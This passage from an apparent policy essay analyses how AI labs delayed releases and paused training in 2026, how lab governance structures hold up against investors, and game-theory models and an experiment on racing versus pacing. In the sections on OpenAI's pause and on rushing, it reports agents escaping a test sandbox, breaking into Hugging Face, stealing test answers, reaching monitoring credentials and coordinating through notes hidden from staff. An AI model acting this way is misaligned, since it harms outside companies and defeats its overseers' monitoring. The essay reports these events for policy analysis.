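We can estimate how much of its lead Anthropic gave up. By 17 July OpenAI had a model within one point of Fable 5. If no rival matched Mythos Preview before then, a general launch in April would have given Anthropic about fourteen weeks on the market without an equal rival. Because it waited until June, it had at most five and a half weeks. That was a substantial loss, but Anthropic could absorb it because it was ahead, much like the leader in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues.

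The restricted release was also good publicity, because warning that the model could break into any major operating system showed how capable it was. The credits gave large companies a free trial, and supplying 50 organisations takes far fewer chips than supplying the public. These benefits don't show that Anthropic was insincere. The security flaws were real, and a company that wanted only attention could have sold the model with a warning. But this case is weaker evidence than the Pentagon dispute, because a limited release was both cautious and in Anthropic's interest.

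### Delays that the government imposed

Some of the longest interruptions in 2026 were involuntary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

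These suspensions show that the government can hold back a release, but not whether the companies would have done so themselves. They also make later decisions harder to interpret, because a lab that expects the government to step in has a selfish reason to slow down first.

### OpenAI stops some of its training

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs as two of the companies. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and stole the answers from Hugging Face.

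OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and earns rewards for good results. On 7 August, OpenAI also stopped any work on its next model, Astra, that didn't meet stricter security rules. It explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). That was a little over five weeks after it disclosed the breach.

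OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused any development over safety, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. The new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the pause, since a lab that was short of chips would be unlikely to add monitoring that needs so much computing power.

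The pause seems to have made Astra safer. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack. Sol, with its usual safeguards switched off, tried to break into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI shouldn't get too much credit for the pause. It might well have paused after the breach even if it didn't care about safety, and Altman himself said the breach had forced the pause. OpenAI's safety policy already required it to pause development of a model that reached the Critical level. The government had also recently delayed one of OpenAI's models, though a White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the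 administration of its own decision to slow Astra's release. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies", because smaller training runs, other research and product work all continued.

The existing policy counts in OpenAI's favour as much as against it. OpenAI could have rewritten its rule, as Anthropic had done with its own in February, but followed it even though doing so was expensive. It also acted on a suspicion that Astra was at the Critical level, before confirming it.

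OpenAI doesn't appear to have fallen behind by delaying Astra. The model went on sale on 3 September, less than four weeks after the company restricted work on it, and soon had a narrow lead on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic and Meta had also found that their models had hacked real systems during testing. *OpenAI's Astra model delay* described the slowdown as perhaps the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model over its hacking ability, which suggests that neither rival had announced a similar slowdown. So a lab can stop some of its training for a few weeks, even if its main competitors don't, and still be among the leaders afterwards, but nobody has tested whether it could do so for six months.

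### Moonshot gives up some hacking skill

The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth.

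American labs have mostly left hacking skills in their models and controlled who can use them. OpenAI's Astra, for example, scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities. Access controls don't work for a lab that publishes its model weights, as Moonshot did in November, because anyone can run the model without the filters. Removing hacking material from the training data makes the published model less skilled, although someone with enough data and chips could train the skill back in.

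Moonshot had reasons besides safety to make the change. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers had found that its earlier model, Kimi K3, would help with cyberattacks without objecting. This may have alarmed foreign customers. Moonshot also probably gave up little, since most people who want an AI model to write software or answer questions don't need it to attack a browser. Still, Moonshot, which is not one of the mission-driven labs, accepted a lower score on a public measure of ability while its rivals were advertising their own scores.

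### When labs hurried

In December 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 drawing users away from ChatGPT, Altman declared a "code red" and told OpenAI's staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that he postponed other projects, including advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, less than two weeks later. The episode shows how fast a lab can change its plans when a competitor catches up. However, the postponed projects were commercial, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI dropped a safety step.

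The Hugging Face breach is more worrying. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools. According to Forlini, the agents had been leaving each other notes on a message board for months without the staff knowing. OpenAI has acknowledged that its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. Hugging Face's chief executive described paying close attention to agents' logs as "101 of agent monitoring".

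OpenAI had never applied that monitoring to all of its work, so it had not dropped a safeguard. By the earlier definition, it cut a corner only if its own staff thought wider monitoring was necessary. The early warnings make it harder to argue that nobody could have known. The clearest reports of a lab shortening a safety step are still those about OpenAI's compressed tests in 2024 and 2025.

### Delaying a release or slowing research

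Labs have been much more willing to delay or restrict a release than to slow their research. Of the cases with a known length and outcome, only OpenAI's pause clearly interrupted the training of more capable models. This is probably because labs give up much less by delaying a release. They lose some sales, but their engineers can still use the model to build the next one. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, so a model can speed up its maker's research even if customers can't buy it. A lab that stops training gives up this advantage while its rivals keep theirs.

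OpenAI's longest known stop lasted a little over five weeks and applied to one large run. This is also much shorter than the extra year that even the milder common rule in Gan's model allows.

Anthropic's pause in late November 2026 applies to the general release of new advanced models. Zarkesh also credits the company with delaying its next large training run, which is closer to a real slowdown in research. Both decisions are too recent for anyone to know how long they will last or what Anthropic will lose by them.

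A delayed release mainly protects the public from people who would misuse a model, and it gives defenders time to prepare. It does much less to reduce the dangers of building and testing the model. For example, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

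## Whether charters, trusts and boards hold against investors

OpenAI's own managers decided to stop work on Astra, and Anthropic's decided to pause its releases. A lab's ownership structure matters most when the managers want to go ahead and somebody else would have to stop them.

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Shareholders who want faster growth can vote out directors who won't deliver it. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to limit this power by letting a charity or a trust choose directors. Safe Superintelligence hoped to escape commercial pressure by not selling products, and DeepMind's founders sought independence after selling the company.

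### OpenAI's charity and its investors

OpenAI started as a non-profit, so it had no shareholders. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars, more than donors were likely to give, so they created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and any profit beyond that belonged to the non-profit. Hardly any investment returns a hundredfold, so the cap did little to reduce the everyday pressure to compete, though it would have mattered if AGI had made OpenAI extremely rich.

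On paper, no investor could overrule the directors of OpenAI's non-profit, who owed their loyalty to the mission. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the company. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but still had no seat on the board.

### The board fires Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Many of them had also been expecting to sell part of their stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dispute put that sale in doubt. Altman returned four days after the firing, and most of the directors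 who had removed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

The directors gave way because nearly everyone at the company they controlled was about to leave, not because a court overturned their decision. One of them, Helen Toner, reportedly told OpenAI's executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. A charity's director could reasonably take that view, but most of the staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, under directors with no such mission. During the crisis, the board asked Anthropic about a merger that would have put Amodei in charge of both labs, but the talks failed.

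Staff will not necessarily defeat a board that tries to stop something dangerous. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the firing, and the directors told employees very little about their reasons. A board would ask much less of its staff by delaying one model and publishing the worrying test results than by removing a popular chief executive with little explanation.

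### Who can enforce a public benefit

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its early days, and OpenAI's business became one in 2025. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The law doesn't set how much weight each interest should get.

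Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Customers, safety researchers and members of the public whom the company has endangered can't sue. Even shareholders will struggle to win, because the law protects a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something a person of sound judgement could approve. Directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

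Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made it much easier for shareholders to sue. Before the listing, an investor needed 2% of the company, which would have been worth $30 billion at the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. An investor now needs about $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. But shareholders can sue whether they think Anthropic is reckless or too cautious. Public benefit status can do little to make directors put safety first, and mainly protects those who already want to.

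For charities, the enforcers are instead state attorneys general, who can act if a charity's leaders misuse its assets or abandon its purpose. This gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a say in OpenAI's plans.

### The 2025 settlement

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control of the business in return for shares. Investors had a strong interest in a simpler structure. For example, a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. After talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

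The new arrangement took effect that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, and investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. In exchange for not objecting, the attorneys general obtained several conditions:

- The foundation appoints and can remove every director of the business.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' profits.
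- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not also sit on the board of the business.

The second condition is stricter than ordinary public benefit law, which would let directors weigh a danger against the money at stake. The committee's power to halt a release is also clearer than any power the 2023 board had. However, most of the people who could use these powers sit on both the foundation's board and the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that because of this overlap, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September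 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, asked a federal court to remove Altman and undo the conversion. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a jury found he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict removed an obstacle to a stock market listing but didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. In June OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing, but said it hadn't decided on the timing and that it might be "a while".

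A stock market listing could reopen OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify it, should the company's structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. They could refuse, but officials who had refused to let a charity lose control might find it harder to turn down a series of smaller changes.

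### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's five members as "financially disinterested". They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders decides the other three seats, because it holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

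The founders needed this share because they own so little of the company. Amodei's stake is about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The two largest strategic investors, Amazon with 14.6% and Google with 13.4%, own far more but have no general vote (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Members of the public bought voting shares, but according to the filing, they generally wouldn't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

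Outside shareholders could gain influence if the founders fell out. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders, Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A quarrel over whether to slow down could therefore hand the decision on three board seats to investors. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. After most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so that nobody can replace the whole board at once, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

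The trust would still choose a majority of directors at that point, but this would give it only indirect control. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. A trustee who wanted to stop a release would normally have to persuade the directors or replace them. The trust's veto over some risk reports is less secure than its power to choose directors, because the veto comes from a safety policy that the board can amend.

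The trust also left part of its power unused for months. One of its four board seats became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong. Although the trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board, the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

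The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they may lack the expertise to judge a dangerous model. The trustees at the listing were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

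Anthropic's lawyers also built in a way to overrule the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a "failsafe" that let a large majority of shareholders change the trust without its consent, with the required majority growing over time. Shareholders could use it to remove corrupt or incompetent trustees, but also trustees who were doing their job. In early October 2026 the full trust agreement was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't check the details. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. Anthropic's structure thus gives strong protection against Amazon, Google and the stock market, but much less against its own founders and staff.

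| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the directors?** | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four and the founders normally choose three |
| **Who can halt a release the managers want?** | The foundation's safety committee | The board, most of whose members the trust chooses |
| **Who could loosen these controls?** | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agreed | The founders and employees together |

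### DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 and later spent years trying to regain some independence. They wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's, arguing that no single company should control a very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. The founders had little to bargain with by then, because Google owned the shares and paid the bills. DeepMind reported a loss of £477 million for 2019, and its parent wrote off more than £1 billion of DeepMind's debt. Google then merged DeepMind with its other main AI research team in 2023, after ChatGPT made a commercial response urgent.

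Independence inside a larger company might not have lasted anyway. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the contract gave an independent board responsibility for the brand's social mission. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business over that board's objections. The board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal and the two sides later settled.

Safe Superintelligence has tried to avoid commercial pressure by having no customers. Its founders said in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so it wouldn't have to rush out a model to match a competitor's launch. But it still depends on investors, who will expect superintelligence to arrive before the money runs out. The roughly $3 billion it had raised by April 2025 would cover only about two weeks of the payments Anthropic has contracted to make in the year from October 2026, nearly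 all of them for computing.

The company's founders have not described any trust or charity with the power to hold it to its plan. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that the plan might change, partly because it could be valuable for people to see powerful AI before it became superintelligent. That may be a sensible reason, but it also shows that the leaders can abandon the plan whenever they find a good argument against it.

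### Does the need for money defeat any structure?

Critics argue that voting rights matter little when a lab constantly needs more capital, because investors who can refuse to fund the next round of computers don't have to win a vote. OpenAI's leaders created a company in 2019 because they needed money, and they removed the cap on returns in 2025 under pressure from investors who could withhold more money. Employees usually own shares too, so a delay that annoys investors also makes the staff poorer.

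This argument is strongest just before a lab raises money and weakest just afterwards. Anthropic had about $131 billion before its listing and expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, for a total of roughly $248 billion. Zinner puts the payments due in the year after September at $70.7 billion, so Anthropic could cover them more than three times over even if investors were angry. But its longer-term commitments are about $900 billion, so it will need to keep growing or raise more money later.

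Some of Anthropic's investors also have influence as suppliers. Google and AMD, for example, have agreed to provide financing under certain conditions, and other contracts set out what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used such rights to pressure the company, but a non-voting shareholder that also supplies the computers has more influence than its lack of votes suggests.

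Companies in other industries provide some evidence that a mission-minded owner can last. Steen Thomsen and co-authors found in 2018 that Danish companies controlled by foundations survived longer than others, replaced their managers less often, and borrowed less. These companies are an easier case than AI labs, though, because many were profitable for decades and could grow without constantly raising money from outsiders. They also didn't have to stop selling their main product because it might cause a catastrophe.

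A foundation with enough control to overrule a company's board may use it to make the company move faster. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls most of the votes at the drug company Novo Nordisk. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other directors agreed to leave after a dispute with the foundation, which wanted quicker changes, partly to make the company more competitive as it lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly.

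Defenders of unusual governance structures reply that one or two decisions may matter more than all the others. Suppose a lab wants to release a model that carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If its safety committee has a 20% chance of stopping the release, the committee lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. That reduction is worth having even if the committee loses every ordinary argument about launch dates.

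The 2025 settlement supports this reply. OpenAI's non-profit status did not prevent years of commercial growth, but it gave two state officials grounds to intervene when the company tried to end the charity's control. Without that status, they would have had no comparable say. The benefit is smaller if a weak structure reassures lawmakers so much that they don't pass a stronger rule. For example, a committee that removes 2 points of risk does more harm than good if, because of it, a legislature drops a law that would have removed 5.

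### Stopping a release that staff and investors want

To stop a popular release, a board or committee would have to learn of the danger in time, have the authority to act, be willing to act, and survive the reaction. If it had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of these four conditions, it would succeed only 41% of the time.

To learn of the danger, a committee needs information that doesn't come only from the managers who want the release. It could have its own technical staff, direct access to the model, and a right to hear privately from worried employees and outside testers. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a deputy then decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If the committee sees only the evidence that satisfied the chief executive, it will seldom have a reason to disagree.

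A safety committee's authority to act should be explicit and in writing, as it is at OpenAI. Anthropic's board includes a safety and risk committee, but the lawyer Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit mandate requiring managers to defer to the board on a release. It also matters what happens if the committee does nothing. If a model can't be released until the committee approves it, cautious members can stop it by withholding approval, but if the committee can only intervene, they have to oppose the whole company just before a launch.

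Whether trustees or directors are willing to resist pressure depends on who they are and what they stand to lose. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, which helps, but they need enough expertise to trust their own judgement when hundreds of engineers tell them they are wrong. Their colleagues also decide each year whether to reappoint them, so a lone dissenter could quickly lose the position. A single, longer term would make dissent easier, though it would also protect a trustee with poor judgement.

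Surviving the reaction is the hardest part, because no charter can make people stay in their jobs. OpenAI's directors might have lasted longer in 2023 if they had prepared an explanation, secured enough money to operate for a year, and agreed beforehand with senior researchers on the evidence that would justify a delay. Staff would also find a temporary halt with a date for new tests easier to accept than an indefinite one. Anthropic would also need to prevent founders and employees who want a release from removing the trustees during the dispute, either by making any removal wait a year or by requiring an outside official to approve it.

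Board oversight is also part of the White House accord, but a government can't order researchers to stay at a lab either. They can leave more easily if a competitor is still training and releasing the kind of model their board has just stopped.

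## When rivals have reason to hold back together

A board that stops a release would lose fewer researchers to competitors if the competitors had stopped too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company paused. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

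Rivals might hold back together even without a law requiring it, because a big enough disaster would end profits for all of them. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when fear of such a disaster is enough to restrain firms that care only about money.

### Two firms and a safety line

In their September model, each of the two firms chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to full speed, and its capability is the total progress it has made. Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate that is slower than full speed and that neither firm can increase.

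A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the safety line. It could then come at any moment, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The danger can grow the further the firm is above the line. If the firm pauses there, the danger remains until safety catches up.

In the model, a firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Its own progress has the larger effect, so both firms gain if they advance together. Development is free, so fear of disaster is the only reason to go slowly.

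A firm that follows the racing strategy goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on its position:

- **Behind its rival:** it goes at full speed until it catches up.
- **Ahead of its rival:** it may stop and wait for its rival or safety to catch up, perhaps after first going a little further. If safety is too far behind, it never stops.
- **Level with its rival:** it goes at full speed up to the safety line, then moves along the line at the speed of safety. If both firms are slightly above the line, they wait. If they are far above it, they race.

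The follower's sprint adds no danger, because the danger depends only on the leader's position. It also makes the leader more willing to wait, since the follower will catch up sooner.

### How much danger is enough?

One of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples is easier to follow if we treat its unit of time as ten years. A firm's own progress at full speed then raises its profits by 20% a year, and its rival's lowers them by 10% a year. Firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety advances at half of full speed.

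The firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace. Both are therefore better off pacing if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year.

But a firm that would gain from slowing down together may still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose the leader's rival will race no matter what. If the leader drops to half speed, it gives up 10 points of its own growth and still loses 10% a year to the rival's progress. It gains by slowing down alone only if the danger is above 10% a year.

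| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Does pacing together pay more than racing together? | Which strategies can last? |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 5%** | No | Only racing |
| **5% to 10%** | Yes | Racing or pacing |
| **Above 10%** | Yes | Only pacing |

In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety as a fraction of full speed, *α* is the growth a firm gets from its own progress, and *β* is the growth it loses to its rival's progress. If the danger grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace that danger with the constant risk that would give a race from the safety line the same value.

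The risk in the example is 9% a year, so either pacing together or racing together can last. Pacing together is worth 4 years of current profits to each firm, and racing together is worth about 3.4. Two firms that both prefer pacing can still end up racing because each expects the other to race.

Suppose one firm is a year ahead and has reached the safety line. It slows to the speed of safety, and its rival catches up two years later. If the rival then paces as well, the leader earns 3.70 years of profits. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to speed up again and earns 3.40. Racing all along would have earned it 3.45. Slowing down is therefore the better choice if the leader sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will pace once they are level.

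Selfish firms can also be least willing to stop when they have gone furthest beyond what is safe. If the danger is the same at any distance above the safe level, two equally advanced firms in this example will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes no more than about 15 months. Otherwise they race forever, because they would give up too much growth by waiting and would still be exposed to the danger in the meantime.

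### Why faster safety progress helps

If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, firms could move faster without getting ahead of it, so they would give up less growth by pacing. The cutoffs would then fall to 2.5% and 5%, and at a 9% risk, pacing would be the only strategy that could last.

In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety methods by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace also speed up when safety progress speeds up, but they stay on the safety line, so the extra speed adds no danger. A safety team's work may therefore do more good if the labs have already begun to pace.

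Faster safety progress doesn't guarantee restraint, though. If danger rises slowly enough as capabilities get further ahead of safety, two firms can keep each other racing even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

### What rivals need to see

When firms can see each other's progress immediately, two equally advanced firms on the safety line can keep pacing whenever both do better that way than if both raced. In the middle range of danger, each can threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

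When firms can hide new models, the conditions that make pacing worthwhile no longer guarantee that it lasts. Suppose a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its maker deploys it. A firm can then race and build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

If racing in the example carries a constant risk of 9% a year, pacing can hold even if firms hide their models for up to about six years. At 6% a year, both firms still benefit from pacing, but it breaks down if models stay hidden for more than about ten and a half months. At 10% or more, cheating isn't worthwhile however long models stay hidden. These times depend on illustrative rates, so a real lab can't use them to judge how long it can safely keep a model hidden. But they show that firms with only a slight preference for pacing need to learn about each other's work quickly.

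Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators, such as METR's, work inside a company to monitor models before release. To sustain pacing, the evaluators would have to tell rivals something about those models, the kind of information Anthropic kept out of METR's October assessment. Evaluators could instead report only whether a lab had passed an agreed level of capability, without explaining how.

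In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose a safety level only once, and seeing rivals' capabilities could increase the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, so seeing a rival's progress also lets them reward it for holding back and punish it for speeding up.

The paper's analysis has an important gap, however, because it treats a hidden AI model as harmless until its maker deploys it. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to break into Hugging Face. If hidden models are dangerous too, racing in secret is somewhat less attractive because the danger begins before the profits do, but the public also faces a danger it can't see.

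### Trust and the temptation to wait

*Racing to Ruin*, published in July, models two firms that cannot resume racing once they stop. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh show that if these delays are long enough, both firms may race until disaster, even in conditions where they would have stopped if each could immediately see the other stop.

They then suppose that each firm doubts whether its rival would ever stop. In their example, with time measured in years, a race brings disaster after about a year on average. If news of a stop takes a year on average to arrive, a firm gains by stopping first when it sees at least an 11% chance that its rival would follow. If news takes four years on average, the firm must see at least a 30% chance.

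Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can also make cooperation harder. If two firms agree to stop on the same day, each may be tempted to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped. Suppose each sees about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If the news takes two and a half years to arrive, their agreement can hold, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous. If it takes one year, the agreement fails. If it takes six months, each firm gains by stopping first, even without an agreement. For distrustful rivals, a small improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than none, while a large one would help.

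### What people did in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some evidence of how people behave under this kind of pressure. The main analysis covers 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each played a company that chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round and could see its opponent's earlier choices.

In each round, Safe development moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

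In the 90% version, both players did well if they held back together, but each was strongly tempted to cheat a little. Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each in a nine-round race, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. A player whose opponent always chose Safe could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, for an expected 99 points.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% levels and found no difference between them. They added the 10% version later, and it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gamble didn't predict their choices.

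The opponent's last move mattered most. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise have chosen it half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers didn't control for players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates link a bigger lead to slightly more Unsafe choices. A lead may therefore encourage caution only in players who are already careful.

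The findings about opponents and leads were exploratory because the researchers looked for them after their planned hypotheses had failed. The experiment also left out the shared danger that is central to Fudenberg and Koh's models. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so an opponent's carelessness was a threat only because it might help the opponent win. Players who feared a common disaster might cooperate more, or they might leave the caution to their opponent. Still, most choices were Unsafe even though players could see each other's moves, so visibility alone is probably not enough to make rivals hold back.

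### A careful lab and a less worried rival

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace themselves more readily if they also counted some of the harm to everyone else. A mission-driven lab says it does this, but its rivals may not share its concern, or even its estimate of the danger.

Suppose a careful lab puts the risk from racing at 9% a year and its rival puts it at 3%. In the earlier example, the rival will race whatever the careful lab does, because its estimate is below 5%. On profit alone, the careful lab would then slow down only if it put the risk above 10%, so at 9% it would race too. If it slowed down anyway, it would reduce the danger only until the rival overtook it and went further above the safety line. The benefit would last longer in Gan's model, where every lab's work adds danger.

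A careful lab might therefore do more good by convincing its rival of the danger than by pausing alone. This supports Anthropic's argument that somebody at the frontier must be able to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The evidence would be more persuasive if the rival could reproduce the behaviour in its own models, because a lab that wants its competitor to slow down has a reason to exaggerate.

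Being in front also helps in the September model, because a pause by the second-placed firm removes no danger and makes the leader less willing to wait. But pacing works only if the leader gives up its lead. In the example with a 9% risk, a leader on the safety line would refuse if it were more than about three years ahead. The leading labs are much closer together than that, so the size of the lead is not the main obstacle today.

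A bigger obstacle is that the model assumes a race with no end. A lab that expects AGI to settle the contest has little reason to fear a rival's threat to race later. Real labs also have no agreed safety line, and two competitors would have more reason to disagree about one than Anthropic and METR had. One lab might think it was still safely short of the line while its rival thought the first lab had cheated by crossing it.

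### From two firms to five

In principle, a larger number of firms can still hold back together. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh note that their result for firms that can immediately see each other stop extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows the rest will see it and have a reason to follow. The last firm still racing has no rival left and prefers to stop as well.

Trust is much harder to establish with more rivals, however, because a single firm that keeps going can still cause the disaster. In the example where news takes a year, a firm would stop first if it saw an 11% chance that its one rival would follow. With four rivals and the same payoffs, it would need to see an 11% chance that all four would follow. If their decisions were independent, each would need to be about 58% likely to follow.

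It is also less clear how several firms would pace. A leader with four followers, unlike a leader with one, might have to choose between waiting for a close second and waiting for a company a year behind. If it waits only for the second, the others may keep racing and refuse to stop when they catch up. Fudenberg and Koh don't model this case.

### Rival states

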